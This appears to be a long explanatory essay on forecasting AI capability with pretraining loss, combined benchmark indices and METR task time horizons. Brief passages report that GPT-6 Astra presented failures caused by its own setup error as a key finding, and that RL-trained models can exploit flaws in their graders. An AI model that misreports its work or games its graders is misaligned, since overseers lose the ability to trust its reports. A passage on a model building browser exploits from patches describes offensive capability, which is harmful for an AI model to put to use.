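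The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured. OpenAI tested only on code, and recent models have trained on more code than earlier ones, so they could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI also concedes that its sample was small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked part of this objection by testing open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' training data ended. Results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that the choice of code explains OpenAI's curve. But Ivanov tested other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than those companies did.

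The chart may also not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more before 2026 than the curve shows. A hidden gain of 0.03 would lower METR's ratio from about seven to about five. The tokenizer change could not have caused the steep fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier.

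Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of OpenAI's gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The difference matters here because a few large runs could use up excess computing power and end the steep slope, while a lasting increase in the pace of research would not run out in the same way.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

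If loss tracked general ability closely, a break this sharp should also appear in indices that combine many tests. It does not appear in Epoch AI's index (ECI) or METR's (MCI). To explain this, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December, according to Techkoll, that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. This skill can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes, and the tests behind both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill in some years and mostly from lower loss in others.

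That could produce a straight line, as in this example with invented numbers. Before 2026, lower loss adds 2 index points a year and better use of output adds 10. Afterwards, they add 8 and 4. Loss falls much faster, yet the index rises by 12 points a year throughout. In this example, the steady trend is partly a coincidence, and the index would rise faster if the use of output began improving quickly again. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich present their explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

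Kaplan's reply to Pachocki contains the clearest evidence that loss misses part of a model's ability. Kaplan compares losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

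GPT-4.5 is a starker case than GPT-4o and o3, because it has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. It has the lowest loss of the four models but comes third on the index. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Loss is still relevant. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Pretraining and reasoning training seem to be separate sources of progress, and a developer can combine them by applying extensive reinforcement learning to a base model with low loss. A forecaster who knows only the loss can estimate how good the base model is, but not how much the developer has since improved it.

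### What a limit on loss would do

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, as the table shows. A developer can also change the measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. If the official test consists of code, for example, a developer could train on less code and more biology, and stay within the limit with a model that knows more about viruses. A test that covered many kinds of text would be harder to evade this way. Ivanov found that results on broad mixtures correlated strongly, but results on individual datasets did not always do so.

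The remaining drawback is that a limit would encourage a shift towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan worries could be more dangerous. One reason to agree is that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the program that grades its code instead of solving the problem. Pretraining has its own risks, but no such grader to exploit. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says that a reliable science of alignment does not yet exist.

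Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences in tokens and fitted

ECI = α + β × loss + γ × release date,

where the loss is that of the base model and the date is that of the finished one. The equation explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The value of γ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so models with the same loss gained about that much each year through improvements elsewhere. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, which means that 52 per cent of the usual progress would have continued at a fixed loss (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If those rates held under a limit, an advance that now takes one year would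 take nearly two.

Ivanov therefore concludes that a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, which might still be worth having. The effect could easily be smaller, because companies were free to improve pretraining during the period Ivanov studied and divided their effort accordingly. Under a limit, they would put more effort into the methods that still worked, so progress at a fixed loss would probably exceed 6.9 points a year. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

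Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has offered to share such data with OpenAI and other developers. Don't Worry About the Vase calls for every developer to publish its losses even if they can't be compared between companies, because the change from one model to the next within a company is informative. Loss could be useful for tracking these changes without serving as a limit, and developers would then have less reason to manipulate it.

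### What loss would have warned of

A forecaster worried about novices misusing AI would have learned little from OpenAI's loss before 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses despite the gains from reasoning training in between. Loss on code is also only indirect evidence about biology. The loss would have been more useful for forecasting cyberattacks in 2026, if Pachocki is right that transformative abilities emerged below a loss of 0.8, because OpenAI could see it falling during pretraining, before any customer had access.

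Loss deserves more weight when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's parameters. Tests measure what the model can do after its training so far, but outsiders can train a published model further with reinforcement learning. A base model with unusually low loss may have abilities that its first published version does not show.

The case for watching loss is stronger for AI that automates AI research. This research improves pretraining, so a faster fall in loss could be an early sign that AI is speeding up the work. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell faster while the capability indices stayed on their earlier trends. But a backlog of human research would produce the same curve, and telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the company, such as how much of the research AI performs. Loss would also not have shown the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which today's research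 agents build on.

Loss is almost no help in projecting failures of widely used agents, because it does not depend on how many agents are running or what their owners let them do. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss can't predict how an agent will behave once it has an API key, the credential that lets a program use another company's service. O'Shei would test in an isolated environment whether agents complete tasks safely and stay within their permissions.

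## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmarks test the finished model, so their scores reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. They also cover skills that people recognise, such as repairing a program or answering a chemistry question. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate past scores on the benchmark closest to the feared harm, but any single benchmark measures progress only over a limited range of ability.

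### Floors, ceilings and Humanity's Last Exam

A test cannot distinguish between models that all score zero or all score 100 per cent. Between those extremes, better models score higher. As models improve over the years, scores on a test therefore trace an S-curve: they stay near the floor, climb steeply, and then flatten out near the ceiling, which is called saturation. The floor can be above zero, since guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and the ceiling is below 100 per cent if the answer key contains mistakes. Poor tests are common. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Epoch AI had enough information to grade four of the benchmarks it reviewed that October, and rated three of them flawed.

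Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly benchmark scores can rise. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported that the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for its new model Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may explain part of the rise.

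A straight line through these two scores rises by three points a month and reaches 100 per cent in July 2027. An S-curve through the same scores gives about 92 per cent for that month and never reaches 100. In either case, models could keep improving long after their exam scores had levelled off. Forecasters in January 2025 had the opposite problem, because a score near the floor gives little idea of when the steep part of the curve will begin. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason.

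Test designers respond to saturation by writing harder or cleaner tests, but scores on a new test cannot extend the old series because the questions differ. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, now has an official refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on that version in an October 2026 run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and this score cannot be added to the series for the original exam.

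Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on it less than a year later.

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. One is contamination, where test questions end up in the training text. If a tenth of an exam's questions leaked and a model memorised the answers, it would score 46 per cent when it could otherwise have scored 40. Developers can also avoid leaks but have the model practise on similar questions, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Keeping the questions private prevents memorisation but not coaching. Coaching distorts a trend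 line most if it starts partway through, because the line then steepens without an equal gain in the abilities the test was meant to represent.

### How ECI joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so that its series can continue after any one of them saturates. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed. They suppose that every model has a capability C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale, much as chess players and chess puzzles can share one rating system. Each benchmark also has a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The share of questions that a model should get right is

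score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

Only the gap between capability and difficulty matters, together with the slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Expected score with one more unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

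The same improvement in the model adds 7 points near the floor, 23 in the middle and 3 near the ceiling. A benchmark with a steeper slope has a shorter useful range, usually because its questions are similar in difficulty.

Researchers can't observe capability or difficulty directly, but they can infer both when models take overlapping sets of tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50 per cent. These results alone don't show which model is better. Suppose a third model took both tests, scoring 95 per cent on the easy one and 5 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0, the old model has a capability of 0 and the third model a capability of 3. The third model's 5 per cent score puts the hard test's difficulty 3 units above its capability, at 6. The new model scored 50 per cent on the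 hard test, so its capability is also 6, which is 6 units higher than the old model's even though the two took no test in common.

Links like this are sensitive to small changes in score near the ends of the curve. If the third model had scored 98 per cent on the easy test instead of 95, its capability would be 3.9, and the new model's would rise by almost one unit to 6.9, even though the new model's own test results were unchanged.

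Real data contain many such links, so any one score has less effect. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores overall, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so they set a zero point by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0. They also set its slope to 1.

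One number per model predicted scores on individual benchmarks fairly well, explaining an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors differed systematically between developers. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

### What the units mean

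The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that a score means nothing in isolation, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes that the two rises are equivalent. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

A model's score can change after its release, as Epoch AI adds results or revises the method. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points when it took the lead. By November 2026, its score was 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Forecasters should therefore download the whole series again before extending it, because adding a new model's score to an old chart could create a false jump.

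Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which adds Bayesian statistics to a technique that educational researchers invented to compare students who had sat different exams. This lets Epoch AI state how confident it is in a ranking. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences at the top of the chart are therefore weak evidence about which company leads.

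Epoch AI introduced the index as "saturation-proof", but that holds only while designers keep adding harder tests and enough models take both the old and the new ones. Perfect scores are also a problem because the formula never produces exactly 100 per cent for any finite capability, so whoever calculates the index must choose a lower score to enter instead. With a slope of 1, entering 99 per cent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. This matters for forecasts because forecasters extrapolate from the results of the leading models, which are the most likely to get perfect scores.

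Ho and colleagues also projected the index to October 2028. On their original scale, scores rise by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which would bring them to about 4.4 units by then. The gain over GPT-5 would be about one and two-thirds times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Converted into a time horizon, the projection is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because time horizon grows exponentially with the index, so modest differences in score become large differences in time.

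They call this forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. So far, the surprises have been scores higher than forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a score that Bogaart and colleagues place above even the faster trend that began with reasoning models.

### AECI and MCI

Anthropic's internal index, AECI, started from Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, according to the same site's page on *Epoch AI*.

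Fable 5.2, for example, scores 174 on ECI but 179.4 on AECI, a figure that *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, takes from Kaplan's post. The best open-weight models have gained about 13 points a year on ECI, by Ivanov's figures. At that rate, the 5.4-point gap equals about five months of progress, so a forecaster who mixed the two indices could shift a predicted date by that much without noticing.

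AECI has the advantage of covering models that the public cannot use yet. Kaplan's post mentions an internal model at 186.3, about 7 points above Fable 5.2. If a dangerous ability matters inside the company before release, as automated AI research does, ECI will reflect it late. But outsiders cannot inspect most of the tests behind AECI, so they cannot check whether Anthropic has trained towards those tests. This also limits what they can conclude from METR's finding that AECI has been rising faster, which EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

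METR's index, MCI, has a narrower purpose. Kinniment and colleagues present it in an evaluation of how far the abilities of publicly available models could accelerate AI research. As an outside evaluator, METR has less reason than a developer to favour a particular company's models. Because the three indices rest on different data, agreement between them is more informative than extra precision in any one.

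### Equal scores, unequal work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts how a model will do on benchmarks. To see how models handle ordinary jobs, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested six of them in October 2026 on tasks from the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against criteria based on what they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

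Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. Yet the two models were roughly level at the top of ECI. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

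The 17-point gap between models with nearly the same index score is a reason for caution when using the index to predict when AI will take over a job, though the result comes from a handful of tasks at one research organisation. The percentages are also hard to interpret because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. GPT-6 Astra could satisfy many criteria for a good research report and still produce one that misled its reader. In the October tests, it ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

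Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement. Benchmarks tend to use clearly defined tasks because a program can grade them and developers can use the same grading for reinforcement learning. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). This weakness affects the risk from automated AI research because choosing what to test is part of a researcher's job. A forecaster who relied on the index alone could predict full automation too early.

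Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons people infer from ECI are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing tidy test problems with messy projects, but this is also the difference that matters to someone who wants to know what models can do inside a company. The ratios are evidence against converting an index score into a length of real work, and weaker evidence about whether the index ranks models correctly.

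A general score can also hide a model's strengths. At the time of Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164. On an index of only software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An analyst worried about attacks on software would have had reason to watch Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

### Testing for a dangerous ability directly

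Because Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear whether the model had become much better at finding flaws in practice. General improvement in the model might explain some of the jump, but it would not explain why the two skills seemed to improve differently, a difference that no single capability score could have shown.

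How much the split matters depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to use an unknown flaw has to find it first, but a published patch shows attackers where a flaw is, and many users will not have installed the patch yet. Epoch AI tested patch-based attacks with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model studied Firefox patches and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The attacks, run offline, used web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them elsewhere. For such attacks, skill at exploiting flaws is enough, so the part of Mythos Preview's record that ran ahead of trend is the more worrying part.

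Indices warn of the same danger less specifically than the Firefox test does. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity benchmarks alone, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Forecasters can use that lag to help estimate when a skill will spread beyond the companies that can restrict it. The Firefox test identifies the skill and gives browser makers a reason to deliver fixes to users sooner.

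Direct tests can also miss risks or give inconclusive results. GLM 5.3 did not manage a similar attack on the Chrome browser, but Epoch AI thinks that better instructions or a stronger model could change that. A model's failure on a test is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because of chemical, biological and similar risks. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove that their models posed such risks nor rule it out.

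Tests of dangerous abilities saturate, as other benchmarks do. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which OpenAI describes as the most the test can measure, so the test cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous. A direct test also covers only a danger that somebody has thought of, and often has too few past results to form a trend. A general capability index has a longer history and may rise with abilities that nobody has tested.

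An analyst can use the direct test to find which index scores are associated with a dangerous ability, and the index to estimate when other models will reach those scores. Suppose closed models first pass a hacking test at 165 points, and the best open-weight model scores 155. At 13.3 points a year, open-weight models would reach 165 in nine months. But if hacking skill ran seven months ahead of trend, as it did in Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could pass the test in two months. Anyone who needs half a year to prepare a defence would have to start before the index gave a clear signal, and repeat the hacking test on each new open-weight model.

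## Task time horizon

The time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures capability in a familiar unit, hours of human work. If a model's 50 per cent time horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert two hours. An ECI score of 174, by contrast, means little without other scores to compare it with.

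### How METR measures it

The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the length would be two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Models get the same instructions as the people and attempt each task several times. Reviewers then look for runs in which a model passed by exploiting a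 flaw in the marking.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. With t for the task's length, this is the same as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.6. For 80 per cent success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 1.6 hours. On the same curve, the model would complete 84 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Because the same model has a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 1.6 hours at 80 per cent, a forecast has to include the success rate.

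The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

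### From 16 hours to a month of work

In METR's 2025 data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. In its January revision, METR (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. For models released since 2023, it found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), compared with 165 days on the old suite.

Most of that difference came from changing the tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened the line between them. The choice of starting year matters even more. Fitting the trend only to models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days on the new suite.

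METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. A 16-hour horizon has to grow 10.4-fold to reach that, which takes 3.4 doublings. If β stays at 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon starts at 1.6 hours and needs 6.7 doublings.

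| Doubling time | Basis | Time until the 50% horizon is a month | Time until the 80% horizon is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January revision | 14.5 months | 29 months |
| 3.6 months | November update | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, January revision | 10 months | 20 months |

Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 doubles the wait in every row, about the same effect as using the seven-month doubling time instead of the 3.6-month one. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is about two doublings away, or a little over seven months at the latest pace. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, notes in a post for METR that the long-run trend pointed to 2030.

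The past trend does not determine which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows four reasonable statistical models that fit the January data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because a straight line and a hyperbola fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse, and because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Kwa also mentions a good argument for expecting growth to become faster than exponential. A system that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Forecasts depend heavily on when that change happens. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one assumption about how much easier each doubling becomes can move the projected arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

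### Running out of long tasks

No task in METR's January suite is longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models now pass most of the suite. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

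Estimates of the time horizon were already very uncertain below that level. Planned Obsolescence gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would take almost 16 months to grow from the lower bound to the upper.

A few tasks can therefore change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop is due to noise from having so few long tasks.

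Because of the shape of the fitted curve, fixing a model's careless mistakes could make it appear less capable. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. To accommodate them, the fitted curve becomes shallower, so it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

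### Do equal multiples mean equal progress?

METR gives each task a single length, but people vary widely in how long they take to complete the same task. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

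Errors in human task times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts the forecast date by about five months if the doubling time is 4.3 months.

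One possible bias could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should. The horizons of recent models would then be too low while those of early models stayed about right, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry. People had completed only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and if the estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

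A doubling may also require different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve also predicted results better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting.

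GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so part of the growth since 2023 came at task lengths where extra minutes added little difficulty. That could be a reason to expect slower growth later, but models passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and the horizon has kept doubling. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the underlying skill must have been improving faster since then to sustain the same pace. They don't dispute the exponential trend. Nobody yet knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, and a forecast of month-long tasks depends on this.

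*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a more basic objection, that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One commenter compares the horizon to pretraining loss, which is also useful because of an observed pattern rather than a theory of intelligence. That comparison supports using the horizon to predict more results of the same kind, but not using software tasks of a few hours to predict when AI will be able to do something as different as inventing a new field of research.

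### Work unlike the test tasks

A model's time horizon varies with the kind of work. Of the misreadings of the chart that Kwa has listed, overlooking this matters most for a forecaster. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

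If horizons in both fields double every 4.3 months, a gap of that size means a delay of about two years. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but the delay stays constant only if the growth rates are equal. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Other fields may therefore be falling further behind.

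Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained. The person doing them starts without knowing the codebase, as a new employee would, so someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR also tries to choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could favour the skills that are improving. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses paid programming jobs. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, but the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

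Naam's comparison with real work inside companies implies an 80 per cent horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If performance on real work is both behind the chart and improving more slowly, a forecaster can't correct the chart by adding a fixed delay.

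A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor guide to what a manager can delegate. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, because failure is costly or hard to spot. In the example above, the formula gives a 98 per cent horizon of about a minute and a half. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. The model may need help half as often, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Kwa recommends that anyone using a horizon to estimate how much research will speed up first measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and correcting the model's work.

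Long horizons are hard to define. A person working alone can do every task in the suite, but projects lasting months usually involve other people. A "three-year horizon" could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, so two forecasters who extrapolate the same trend to that horizon could be predicting different things.

### METR's newer measurements

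The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tries to address the shortage of long tasks and the tidiness of the existing ones, and reports METR's capability index alongside time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some of these require judgement, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people on them.

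Models are improving at tasks without checkable answers. Newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Grades like these make a weak trend line because nobody knows how much improvement separates one from the next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

For research problems with a numerical score, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the agent would improve the score more than people would, and on larger ones it would improve it less. Unlike the time horizon, this measure includes the cost of running the model and its experiments, and it counts partial progress rather than only pass or fail.

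METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that cutting training time by 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which METR values at roughly $2,500. METR then gave agents a version of the program that trained the model in under 86 seconds and let them spend more than $10,000 trying to make it faster.

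GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from random variation in training times and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Across the models, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. An agent at the top of that range delivers about a 1.2 per cent improvement before people become better value for money, which is a small contribution to a problem on which human researchers have spent far more.

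A company can't get the same gain again by running such an agent a second time. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The first run takes the improvements within reach, so few are left for the second. People find more kinds of improvement, so their progress slows down later.

The estimate depends on two interviews, a guess about wages and one contest, and METR doesn't know whether developers had trained their models on that contest. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful. The measure also covers agents only when they work alone, although people and agents together may achieve more than either would separately. Still, it has an unusually clear end point. Once agents give better value than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon no longer exists.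 METR writes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated.

### If computing power grows more slowly

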